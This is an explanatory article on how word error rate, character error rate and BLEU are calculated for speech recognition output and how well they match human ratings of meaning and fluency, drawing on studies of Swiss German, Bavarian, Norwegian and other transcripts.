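# How well word and character error rates match human judgments of speech recognition output

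## What do word error rate, character error rate and BLEU count?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. To measure how well a system performs, developers run it on recordings that people have already transcribed, then compare the system's text (the hypothesis) with the human transcript (the reference). Word error rate (WER) is the number of word edits needed to turn the hypothesis into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in the hypothesis also occur in the reference.

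WER remains the de facto standard for benchmarking (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025, *A Text-to-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems*). *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives rough WER figures from 2023 and 2024: 1.4% on clearly recorded English audiobooks, 11% on telephone calls between relatives, and 25.5% on dinner parties with distant microphones. These figures measure how far the output is from one particular transcript. A person reading the output wants to know whether it keeps the meaning and reads naturally, and WER can fail to reflect this even in a six-word sentence.

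*Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone telling a device to "set an alarm for 7 am". One system writes "set a alarm for 7 am", and another writes "cancel an alarm for 7 am". Any user would choose the first, because it contains only a harmless grammatical error, while the second reverses the request. Yet WER, CER and BLEU each rank the two transcripts differently.

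### Aligning the two texts

WER and CER use the minimum edit distance, which is the smallest number of edits that turns the reference into the hypothesis. An edit can be a substitution, which puts a different word in place of a reference word, a deletion, which leaves a reference word out, or an insertion, which adds a word that the reference lacks. When each edit counts as 1, the total is the Levenshtein distance. Comparing words by position would not work, because if a system dropped the opening word, every later word would move up one place and the whole sentence would be marked wrong.

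Trying every possible series of edits would take far too long. The textbook's chapter *Words and Tokens* sets out the usual shortcut, dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the distances between shorter pieces. Let D[i, j] be the distance between the first i units of the reference and the first j units of the hypothesis. Reaching an empty text from i units takes i deletions, and reaching j units from an empty text takes j insertions. Those values fill the first column and first row of a table. Every other cell follows from three neighbours:

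$$D[i,j]=\min\begin{cases}D[i-1,j]+1 & \text{(deletion)}\\ D[i,j-1]+1 & \text{(insertion)}\\ D[i-1,j-1]+c & (c=0\text{ if the units match, otherwise }1)\end{cases}$$

The units can be words or characters. Here is the full table for turning "set" into "cancel", letter by letter:

| | (empty) | c | a | n | c | e | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **s** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
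| **e** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| **t** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

In the cell where "e" meets "e", the letters match, so the 4 from the cell to the upper left is copied unchanged. The bottom-right cell holds the answer, 5. Tracing back through the choices that produced it gives the alignment. The "t" becomes "l", the "e" stays, the "s" becomes one of the first four letters of "cancel", and the other three letters are insertions.

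The edit distance between a reference and a hypothesis has a single value, but several alignments can achieve it. Borgholt and colleagues give an example with the reference "some things are worth noting" and the hypothesis "something worth nothing period". The distance is five edits, and eleven alignments achieve it. Five of those alignments count "worth" as an error, even though the system got it right. The choice of alignment doesn't affect the WER, but it does affect which words are counted as wrong, so claims about which words a system gets wrong depend partly on the software's arbitrary choice of alignment.

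Scoring programs also differ in the penalties they use to align words. The manual for sclite, the long-standing scoring tool from the US standards agency NIST, gives penalties of 3 for an insertion, 3 for a deletion and 4 for a substitution. The program then counts the edits in the alignment it has found. With those penalties, the alignments that match "worth" total 17 and the others total 19, so sclite would select one that sensibly matches "worth". However, its count can occasionally exceed the minimum number of edits. For example, if a five-word hypothesis begins with the last two words of a five-word reference and continues with three unrelated words, plain edit distance gives five substitutions. The alignment with the lowest total penalty in sclite has three deletions and three insertions, which makes six errors.

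### Word and character error rate

With S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of a telephone utterance with 13 reference words, where the hypothesis has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion. Its WER is 10/13, or 76.9%. In the alarm example, replacing "an" with "a" is one substitution in six words, and so is replacing "set" with "cancel". Both hypotheses have a WER of 1/6, or 16.7%, because the formula gives every word the same weight. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers generally agree a metric should give more weight to a word like "Tuesday" than to a word like "of", but that they also generally struggle to find weights that suit every application.

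WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but don't increase the number of reference words that the errors are divided by. If the reference is "call mum" and the hypothesis is "call my mum at home", there are three insertions over two reference words, so the WER is 150%. McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, object that this makes the absolute value hard to interpret and treats missing and surplus words unequally. They compare a transcript that omits half of the reference words and gets the rest right with one that contains every reference word plus an equal number of spurious ones. The first has a WER of 50%, the second 100%. Whether the second is twice as bad depends on what the transcript is for. Someone searching an archive may well prefer it, since it contains every reference word.

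WER is also coarse for short sentences. With a six-word reference, it can only be a multiple of 1/6. Kim and colleagues' set of 10,000 commands to a voice assistant averages 2.4 words per command, and for a two-word command WER moves in steps of 50 percentage points. Many hypotheses of very different quality therefore get the same score. These ties also complicate any count of how often a metric agrees with human preferences.

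CER applies the same formula to characters:

$$\text{CER}=\frac{S_c+D_c+I_c}{N_c}$$

It is the usual measure for Mandarin, whose writing does not put spaces between words. In other languages it offers a finer scale. The alarm reference has 16 letters and digits and 5 spaces, so N is 21. Writing "a" for "an" deletes one character, for a CER of 1/21, or 4.8%. Writing "cancel" for "set" takes the five edits in the table above, for a CER of 5/21, or 23.8%. (Software that ignores spaces would divide by 16, which changes the values and leaves the order alone.)

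The harmless hypothesis therefore has the lower CER, as it should, but the reason is spelling, since "cancel" is a long word that shares one letter with "set". If the system had written "set an alarm for 1 am", the alarm would ring six hours early, but the CER would be 1/21, the same as for the missing "n".

All these counts depend on normalisation, which rewrites the reference and hypothesis in a common form, such as lower case without punctuation, before scoring. Jurafsky and Martin list common rules for English, which also remove or standardise "uh" and "um", treat "I'm" and "I am" alike, write out numbers and dates, and unify British and American spelling.

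### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues (2002) devised BLEU because human evaluation of machine translation was slow and expensive. Unlike WER, BLEU starts from the hypothesis and counts matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p<sub>n</sub> is the share of the hypothesis's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

A plain share would be easy to exploit. The hypothesis "alarm alarm alarm alarm alarm alarm" consists entirely of words from the reference and would earn a perfect single-word precision. BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting an n-gram no more often than it occurs in the reference, and p<sub>1</sub> falls to 1/6. The score combines the four precisions by their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. In the form that *TensorBLEU* (2025) restates,

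$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\times\exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\right)$$

With c words in the hypothesis and r in the reference, BP is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller. The penalty is necessary because precision does not account for missing words. The fragment "alarm for 7 am" has perfect precision at all four lengths, but BP lowers its score to exp(1 − 6/4), about 0.61. Software usually prints BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100, so 0.61 appears as 61.

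Both alarm hypotheses have six words, as the reference does, so BP is 1 and only the precisions matter. "Set a alarm for 7 am" matches five of its six single words. Of its five word pairs, "set a" and "a alarm" fail. Two of its four triples match, and one of its three runs of four:

$$\left(\tfrac56\times\tfrac35\times\tfrac24\times\tfrac13\right)^{1/4}=\left(\tfrac1{12}\right)^{1/4}\approx0.54$$

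"Cancel an alarm for 7 am" also has one wrong word, but that word stands at the edge of the sentence and spoils only one n-gram of each length:

$$\left(\tfrac56\times\tfrac45\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac23\right)^{1/4}=\left(\tfrac13\right)^{1/4}\approx0.76$$

BLEU scores the hypothesis with the wrong meaning well above the one with the wrong article. Even the fragment "alarm for 7 am", which has no verb, scores higher than "set a alarm for 7 am". These differences come from where the error falls in the sentence, which no user would consider relevant.

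| Hypothesis | WER | CER | BLEU (unsmoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| set a alarm for 7 am | 1/6 | 1/21 | 0.54 |
| cancel an alarm for 7 am | 1/6 | 5/21 | 0.76 |
| set an alarm for 1 am | 1/6 | 1/21 | 0.54 |

The third row repeats the early alarm example. Its wrong word is second from the end, which mirrors the position of "a" in the first row, and the two hypotheses get the same score on each of the three metrics.

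BLEU has a further weakness on single sentences. Suppose the system had written "set an alarm at 7 am". Five of the six words are right, but no four-word sequence matches the reference, so p<sub>4</sub> is zero. Because BLEU uses a geometric mean, the whole score is then zero, the same as for gibberish. Smoothing avoids this by replacing zero counts with small positive numbers, but the score then depends on the smoothing method as well as on the text. Chen and Cherry (2014) compared several methods in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. Exponential smoothing, a common choice, replaces the first zero count with one half, the next with one quarter, and so on. Here p<sub>4</sub> becomes 1/6 and the sentence scores about 0.38.

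*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points in BLEU between common configurations, mainly because research groups split the reference into words and normalised it in different ways. Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program with fixed and reportable settings, which has since become the standard implementation.

BLEU is easiest to justify in speech recognition when the desired text differs from the spoken words. Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, tested recognisers on children's stories in dialects from south-east Germany and scored the output against Standard German, a task close to translation. They used SacreBLEU with exponential smoothing, but without the option that shortens the n-grams for very short texts. Without that option, a perfect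 three-word transcript scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence. Their sentences average about twelve words, so the effect on their results is probably small, but it would be serious for voice commands.

### One sentence or a whole test set

Developers rarely publish a score for a single sentence, and there are two ways to combine many sentences into one score. A corpus score is the total number of errors in the test set divided by the total number of reference words. The alternative is to score each sentence and take the mean. If a test set contains a two-word command and a twenty-word sentence, each with one error, the corpus WER is 2/22, or 9.1%. The mean of the sentence scores, 50% and 5%, is 27.5%.

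Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, show where the gap comes from, using a simplified BLEU with m<sub>i</sub> matches among the w<sub>i</sub> n-grams of sentence i and w n-grams in all:

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{w}\cdot\frac{m_i}{w_i}\qquad\text{against}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac1k\cdot\frac{m_i}{w_i}$$

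The corpus score is also an average of sentence scores, but it weights each sentence by its length, while the plain mean weights all k sentences equally. The same algebra applies to WER, with errors in place of matches and reference words in place of n-grams.

Cavalin and colleagues also argue, from experiments on 492 sets of machine translation output, that the plain mean follows human judgment much better. In the same experiments, they averaged corpus BLEU over 1,000 random resamplings of each test set. That average should be close to the ordinary corpus score, but the two correlated at only 0.53. Corpus scores on large test sets also behaved much like scores on a single sentence. Both results point to a fault in how they computed the corpus score. Until someone rules that out, the experiments are weak evidence, though the algebra does not depend on them.

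Practice varies by metric and purpose. Papineni and colleagues chose the length-weighted form for BLEU. This form also makes smoothing largely unnecessary, because a whole test set almost always contains some matching four-word runs. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, written for an evaluation of search in spoken news, lists both a pooled WER and a mean WER per story. Blaschke and colleagues report sentence means for all three metrics. Studies of human judgment usually need sentence scores because people rate one sentence at a time.

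### Correlation with ratings

To find out whether a metric follows human opinion, researchers collect ratings for many hypotheses and calculate a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when each hypothesis has its metric score x on one axis and its rating y on the other:

$$r=\frac{\sum(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

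A value of 0 means no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line prediction from the metric explains, so a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6 leaves 64% unexplained. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores and ratings, with tied values sharing their average rank. It measures only how well the two orders agree. One hypothesis with a WER of 300% can shift Pearson's r considerably, but it affects ρ only through its rank.

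The sign of a metric's correlation with human ratings depends on which way each scale runs. Error rates rise as quality falls, so if a high rating means a good transcript, WER and CER correlate negatively with the ratings and BLEU correlates positively. Blaschke and colleagues, whose raters gave 1 to the worst output and 5 to the best, report negative correlations for the two error rates. Kim and colleagues coded an exact match as 0 and a nonsensical hypothesis as 3, so their correlations for WER and CER are positive. For comparing metrics, a correlation's distance from zero matters rather than its sign.

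## How are people asked to judge meaning and fluency?

Two studies can report different correlations between the same metric and human ratings because they asked raters different questions or gave them different material to work from.

### The Swiss German survey

Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, asked people to rate the output of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser. Swiss German is a group of spoken dialects without a standard written form, and people in German-speaking Switzerland mostly write Standard German, so a recogniser has to translate as well as transcribe. The researchers wanted to know whether Whisper large-v3 could transcribe the interviews with psychiatric patients that were planned for a study on suicide prevention. They tested it on about 30 minutes of mock clinical interviews and wrote the Standard German reference transcripts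 themselves.

For the survey, they picked three conversations at random and took 119 sentence pairs from them. Sentence A was the reference and sentence B was Whisper's output. Twenty-eight native speakers of German or Swiss German gave each pair two scores, one for how far B kept the meaning of A and one for how fluent and natural B was. Each point on the two scales had a description, roughly as follows:

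| Score | Meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Matches the sense of the original completely | Natural, faultless German |
| 4 | Something is missing, but the sense is broadly the same | Fairly fluent |
| 3 | Right in some parts but not in all | Not quite fluent, a little odd |
| 2 | Hardly matches the original sense | Barely acceptable |
| 1 | Does not match at all | Unacceptable |

Raters were told to ignore punctuation and to rate the fluency of B independently of A, the reference. The references kept the fillers of spontaneous speech. One reads, roughly, "and it's just so mega cosy somehow, well, so", and Whisper dropped the "and" and the trailing words. If raters judged fluency by closeness to A, they would mark Whisper down for writing tidier German. A wrong word would also lower both the meaning and fluency scores, so the two scales would measure much the same thing.

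The mean scores were 4.36 for meaning and 4.39 for fluency. WER on the interviews was 0.33 when Whisper processed whole recordings and 0.37 when it processed short clips. Part of this WER comes from correct translations that differ from the reference. The survey can't show how closely WER and the ratings correlate, because WER was calculated over all the interviews and the ratings were published only as means over the 119 pairs.

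Dolev and colleagues also report standard deviations of 0.24 for meaning and 0.39 for fluency. Judging by the standard errors, these figures describe the spread between the 28 raters' average scores. So the raters differed more in how strictly they judged fluency than meaning, perhaps because they could compare meaning with sentence A but had no reference for fluency.

In the sentence with the lowest mean, 2.31, an interviewee says she usually eats something small in the evening because she isn't very hungry, but Whisper wrote "something huge". One word in twelve is wrong, so the WER is 8.3%, far below the figure for the interviews as a whole. Another interviewee got up at quarter past six, but Whisper wrote "4.15". That sentence has a WER of 5/9, or 56%, but "6.15" would have given the same WER because the reference gives the time in words. Both outputs are good German with the wrong meaning.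 Some of the other low-scoring sentences are obviously wrong, such as one where the snooze button became a "Schlamasseltasche", a nonsense word that means something like "bad luck bag".

Dolev and colleagues give one mean for each of these sentences and don't say whether it covers meaning, fluency or both. If 2.31 were the average of both, the mean fluency score would be only 3.62 even if every rater gave a 1 for meaning, and that is low for a sentence with faultless grammar. Either the figure covers meaning alone, or raters let the reference influence their fluency scores despite the instruction.

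### Why meaning and fluency can come apart

Meaning is a relation between the transcript and what the speaker said, while fluency is a property of the transcript alone. Someone who has neither the recording nor a reference can judge fluency but not whether the meaning is right. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, express the difference in probabilities. For a source x and an output y, accuracy corresponds to p(x|y), the probability of the source given the output, and fluency to p(y), the probability of the output as a piece of text. By Bayes' theorem,

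$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Lim and colleagues study translation, but the formula also holds when x is a recording and y a transcript. If noise makes a recording fit many transcripts about equally well, p(x|y) is nearly the same for each, so the most probable transcript depends mostly on p(y). That transcript will be a likely sentence, but the speaker may not have said it.

Over a whole test set, meaning and fluency scores still tend to correlate, since a difficult recording lowers both. In a large collection of rated machine translations, Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between accuracy and fluency. Among translations of the same sentence, however, the correlation was usually negative. They explain this with the formula: good candidates have similar values of p(y|x), so a candidate with a higher p(x|y) must have a lower p(y). For speech recognition this is only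 a prediction, because their data contain no transcripts. But it is a reason to keep both scales even if they correlate across a test set, because the two scores may conflict when someone compares transcripts of the same recording.

Recognisers differ in how much p(y) influences their output. Models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) turn audio into characters without further information about which words are plausible. Whisper's decoder acts as a language model, so the words it has already produced affect the ones that follow. Newer systems connect a speech encoder to a large language model. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes efforts to reduce these language models' bias towards words that often occur together.

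In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2025) had one annotator judge the output of four recognisers on 125 voice assistant requests, read aloud in both German and Bavarian. For each transcript, the annotator answered yes or no to whether it was fluent German and, separately, whether it kept the meaning. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. Some are ranges because the paper reports how many transcripts passed both of these tests and a third one on keywords, but not how many passed both regardless of the third.

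| Recogniser | Decoder | German: meaning lost | Of these, fluent | Bavarian: meaning lost | Of these, fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R 300M | CTC | 67 | 0–18 | 121 | 0 |
| MMS 1B | CTC | 68 | 10–21 | 118 | 0–1 |
| Whisper small | Language model | 40 | 26–30 | 115 | 8–12 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Language model | 20 | 18 | 100 | 12–19 |

On German audio, Whisper large-v3 lost the meaning far less often than the CTC models, but 18 of its 20 failures were fluent German. A reader without the recording could spot most of XLS-R's failures and almost none of Whisper's. The contrast is partly due to spelling, because the annotator counted major misspellings as a lack of fluency and CTC models misspell more. It also rests on one annotator and one speaker, though it fits the difference between the decoders. A lower error rate therefore doesn't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to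 catch.

The extreme case is hallucination, which Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, describe as fluent text unrelated to the speech. When they disrupted the internal processing of two recognisers without a Whisper-style decoder, the output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 judged outputs was a fluent fabrication. But in 4 of 16 Whisper transcripts of Swiss German, Dolev and colleagues found a sentence that nobody had spoken. One transcript added "My wife, whom I loved so much" while an interviewee was talking about her mother's death. A rating task built from sentence pairs can easily miss such errors, because an invented sentence has no reference sentence to pair with.

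*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Koenecke and colleagues that about 1% of Whisper transcriptions contain unsupported content, and that roughly 38% of those are potentially harmful or misleading. Language model decoders can also fail in ways any reader would notice. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), masking 30% of the audio led Whisper small to insert 51,797 extra words, 86% of them in loops of repeated phrases.

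### One score or two

Many studies ask for a single score. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) used a continuous scale from 1 to 5. The researchers told raters to separate transcripts by 0.1 or less for minor differences, and by at least 1 for major differences affecting legibility and meaning. Each rater had to decide how much an awkward phrase should count compared with a wrong word, and the score doesn't show what they decided. Kim and colleagues based their four levels on usefulness. A transcript with errors was still "useful" if the voice assistant could carry out the task, so clumsy grammar mattered little unless it interfered with the task.

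Other researchers ask raters about only one dimension. For *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), 25 lay raters and 5 experts answered yes or no to whether a transcript was consistent in meaning with its reference. Averaging their answers gives a graded score, but a lower average shows more disagreement, not necessarily a more serious error. *Mind the Pause* (2026), on correcting speech transcripts, has raters score fluency alone and allows a high score for a factually wrong sentence. Its ratings still don't fully separate fluency from meaning, because raters see a fluent reference next to the output and the descriptions of the lower scores mention unclear or only partly understandable meaning.

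Separate scales can also affect each other. In *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023), almost all annotators scored individual qualities before giving an overall score. The researchers suspected that this drew attention to those qualities and influenced the overall score.

Users don't always want fluent output. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), people scored how well a translation preserved the speaker's hesitations and repetitions, separately from its meaning. A transcript that kept every "um" would score well on that scale but poorly on a fluency scale.

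### Scoring each transcript or choosing between two

Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, argue that when raters give absolute scores, their standards shift during a session depending on the transcripts they have already seen. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression from a different task, but the researchers cite similar order effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech.

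Better evidence on how to reduce the noise comes from translation. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English-to-Japanese output from 0 to 100. The average gap between two raters fell from 15.9 points to 13.4 when the researchers added detailed descriptions of the score bands, fixed steps of five points and a tutorial. They made these changes together, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the descriptions. In a larger trial, the gap was 20.0 points when raters saw one translation at a time and 17.0 when they saw three side by side. But seeing three did not make each rater more consistent, as scores from the same rater for the same translation differed by 9.7 points with one translation on screen and 10.5 with three.

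The trial also shows that "absolute" scores depend on the layout. All ten sources of translations, including a human translator, scored higher when raters saw two translations at a time instead of one, and the average rose from about 73 to about 80. Position on the screen made little difference, and showing a translation beside a better one lowered its score by only about half a point. A mean of 4.36 out of 5 in one survey therefore can't be compared directly with a mean from a survey that presented its sentences differently.

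Raters can also choose between two hypotheses instead of using a scale. In the French data set HATS, by Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2023), and its English successor by Sharma and colleagues, raters see a reference with two hypotheses and choose the better one. Neither data set allows ties, so raters have to guess when the hypotheses are equally good, and an odd number of raters produces a winner even then. Sharma and colleagues also found a 5% bias towards the hypothesis labelled A when the two were close in quality. They had randomised the order, which stops the bias from favouring one recogniser, but the bias still adds noise.

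Kim and colleagues offered an "equal" option, which meant people didn't have to guess, but the same answer could mean that both transcripts were perfect or that both were useless. Paired choice shows which transcript is better but not how good either one is.

Instructions to raters can leave open how to weigh meaning against fluency. Bañeras Roux and colleagues deliberately gave minimal instructions so that people would apply their own criteria. Sharma and colleagues asked raters to choose the hypothesis that better preserves meaning, reads more fluently and is easier to understand. If the speaker said "set an alarm for 7 am", the hypothesis "set a alarm for 7 am" would better preserve the meaning, but "cancel an alarm for 7 am" would read more fluently. A rater following that instruction would still have to decide which matters more.

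### What the raters see and who they are

Kim and colleagues had raters listen to the audio, and Thennal D K and colleagues gave them both the audio and the reference. The two HATS teams and Dolev and colleagues gave raters only text. Without audio, raters compare a hypothesis with a written reference, as the metrics do, but they can't tell when the reference is wrong. They also see spelling differences that a listener wouldn't think about. Bañeras Roux and colleagues suggest that this may have affected their comparison of WER and CER.

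Raters who have the reference or the audio already know what the speaker said, so a garbled transcript can seem clearer to them than it would to a real reader. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, worded their question to address this. Two clinicians compared the correct and automatic versions of a patient's words, with the preceding conversation for context, and judged whether reading the automatic transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They could answer no change, a change with minimal clinical impact or a change with significant clinical impact. A system that turned "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding" would produce a fluent sentence with a small WER and a possibly dangerous meaning. The labels measure clinical consequences rather than meaning in general, so a badly mangled remark about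 the weather could get the lowest impact score.

Background knowledge matters outside medicine too. In one of the worst-rated Swiss sentences, the Forchbahn, a Zurich train line, became a "Furchtbahn", or "fright train". Someone from Zurich would probably guess the right word, but a German speaker from elsewhere might not. Dolev and colleagues recruited students, colleagues and acquaintances, so their raters may not represent the people who would use the transcripts. Sharma and colleagues first recruited unpaid volunteers, then people offered a one-in-six chance of winning 20 Canadian dollars.

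### Which sentences they rate

Dolev and colleagues rated ordinary output from three conversations, so their averages describe those conversations reasonably well. But most scores were near the top of the scale, which left little variation for a metric to predict. Blaschke and colleagues later used the same two dimensions for their dialect stories, which were harder for Whisper to transcribe.

Other teams chose their sentences to suit a particular purpose. Thennal D K and colleagues left out clips shorter than five seconds, which excludes most voice commands. Ellis and colleagues removed transcripts that matched the reference perfectly and added extra ones with a WER of at least 0.4, so the share of dangerous errors in their sample differs from the share a clinic would see. Bañeras Roux and colleagues chose difficult pairs for the French HATS data, including many with equal WER and others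 on which two metrics disagreed. WER was bound to do worse on these pairs than on a random sample because so many were ties. Sharma and colleagues sampled at random from all pairs in which at least one hypothesis differed from the reference, but their recordings were clearly read speech from audiobooks.

The choice of which transcripts to rate can change a correlation even if the metric and the raters stay the same. A perfect transcript has a WER of zero and will usually get the top rating, so a sample with many perfect transcripts and a few very bad ones makes almost any metric seem to match human ratings well. Removing both extremes leaves the middling transcripts, on which people and metrics are most likely to disagree.

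## How closely do the metrics follow ratings of meaning and fluency?

On single sentences, WER and CER correlate with people's ratings of meaning and fluency at a little under 0.6, and BLEU at about 0.5. These figures come from a 2025 study by Blaschke and colleagues, who used 612 sentences from their Betthupferl collection of dialect stories, taking two stories for each of Bavaria's seven administrative regions. Professional speakers had read the stories in Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic dialects. Whisper large-v3, the best of the 14 models in the study, transcribed the recordings, and the researchers scored its output against Standard German references.

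Three native speakers of German rated the output from 1 to 5 on each scale. Two of them rated every sentence and the third rated 246. The average was 3.9 for meaning and 3.7 for fluency, each with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the scores were less bunched near the top than in the survey by Dolev and colleagues. Blaschke and colleagues calculated Spearman's ρ for each annotator separately and then averaged the results:

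| Rating | WER | CER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | −0.57 | −0.56 | 0.48 |
| Fluency | −0.59 | −0.56 | 0.51 |
| Mean of the two | −0.63 | −0.61 | 0.53 |

The coefficients vary little between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. BLEU trails WER by 0.08 to 0.10 in every row. CER has no advantage over WER here, although Thennal D K and colleagues found one in all three languages they tested.

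The two human scales correlate at 0.73. The meaning score for a sentence predicts an annotator's fluency score better than any of the three metrics does.

All three metrics correlate best with the mean of the two ratings. Blaschke and colleagues take this as a sign that the metrics partly capture the interplay of meaning and fluency, but simple arithmetic explains it just as well. If two ratings M and F have the same spread, the correlation between a metric x and their average is

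$$r_{x,(M+F)/2}=\frac{r_{xM}+r_{xF}}{\sqrt{2\,(1+r_{MF})}}$$

Ignoring signs, the formula gives correlations of 0.62 for WER, 0.60 for CER and 0.53 for BLEU, all within 0.01 of the reported values. It is exact for Pearson's coefficient and approximate for Spearman's. Averaging two scores cancels some of the variation unique to each, which raises the correlation for any metric that correlates with both.

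### What a correlation of 0.6 allows

Suppose that WER and a group of people each rank ten transcripts from best (1) to worst (10):

| Transcript | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by WER | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by people | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Spearman's ρ for these ranks is 0.6. WER separates the better half of the ten transcripts from the worse half reasonably well. The five transcripts with the lowest WER have an average human rank of 4.2, and the other five average 6.8. WER is much less reliable for comparing two transcripts, and it puts 12 of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order. It gets four of the nine pairs of neighbours (A and B, B and C, and so on) wrong, which is hardly better than chance, but only two of the 15 pairs that are at least five places apart.

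The same pattern holds in large samples. If the metric and the ratings jointly follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, the share of pairs in the right order is

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A metric that correlates with human ratings at r = 0.6 has a 70% chance of ranking two transcripts in the same order as the ratings do. At r = 0.5, roughly BLEU's correlation, the chance is 67%. It also depends on how far apart the two metric scores are. At r = 0.6, the chance is about 60% when the scores differ by half a standard deviation and 86% when they differ by two. These percentages are only a guide because real ratings on a five-point scale contain many ties.

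In *Perceptual and Task-Oriented Assessment of a Semantic Metric for ASR Evaluation*, Rugayan, Salvi and Svendsen (2023) report a Pearson correlation of −0.604 between WER and human scores of Norwegian transcripts. They asked 40 native speakers to score 30 transcripts from 1 to 5 against their references, without audio. The speech came from monologues, radio news and parliamentary questions, and the recogniser was a neural network that combined CTC with an attention-based decoder. The survey was mainly designed to test an embedding metric.

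Rugayan and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the 1,200 individual scores from WER. The line explained 34% of the variation, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.79 points. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the score from WER. Averaged over the five possible scores, it was right 36% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did especially badly on transcripts that people had scored 2, or "Poor", meaning that they were partly intelligible but meant something entirely different from the reference. A user would want a quality measure to identify these transcripts, but the classifier predicted "Good" for about half of them. More than half of all scores were 4 or 5, which pushed the classifier towards high predictions.

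The coefficient is imprecise because the survey covered only 30 transcripts. If they are a random sample, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.8, and adding more raters would narrow it only slightly.

### Voicemail in 2011 and business mail in 2015

Mishra, Ljolje and Gilbert (2011), in *Predicting human perceived accuracy of ASR systems*, reported a similar correlation of 0.65 between WER and human judgments of voicemail transcripts. Their own metric, Human Perceived Accuracy, had a correlation of 0.91. It weights types of error differently because people judge errors that distort the message more harshly. Squaring the correlations shows that WER accounted for 42% of the variation in the judgments and Human Perceived Accuracy for 83%. On this task, then, most of the variation that WER missed was predictable from the errors and can't have been random disagreement between people.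 Both correlations are for voicemail and the recognisers of 2011, which made different errors from today's.

Itoh, Kurata and colleagues (2015), in *A Metric for Evaluating Speech Recognizer Output based on Human-Perception Model*, had people rate the same transcripts with and without audio. IBM's Attila recogniser had produced the transcripts from everyday business mail in Japanese. The texts had at least ten characters and averaged 14. A quarter had a CER below 20%, half were between 20% and 35%, and the remaining quarter were between 35% and 50%.

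Five students and researchers each scored 48 texts from 0 (best) to 5. They first read the text alone and judged how easy it was to understand, like someone receiving a message. Then they listened to the recording and judged how well the text conveyed it, like the person who had dictated it. The Spearman correlations with their scores were:

| Metric | Before listening | After listening |
|---|---|---|
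| CER | 0.456 | 0.368 |
| BLEU on runs of one to three characters | 0.414 | 0.307 |
| Syllable error rate | 0.498 | 0.474 |
| Best model trained on the ratings | 0.715 | 0.638 |

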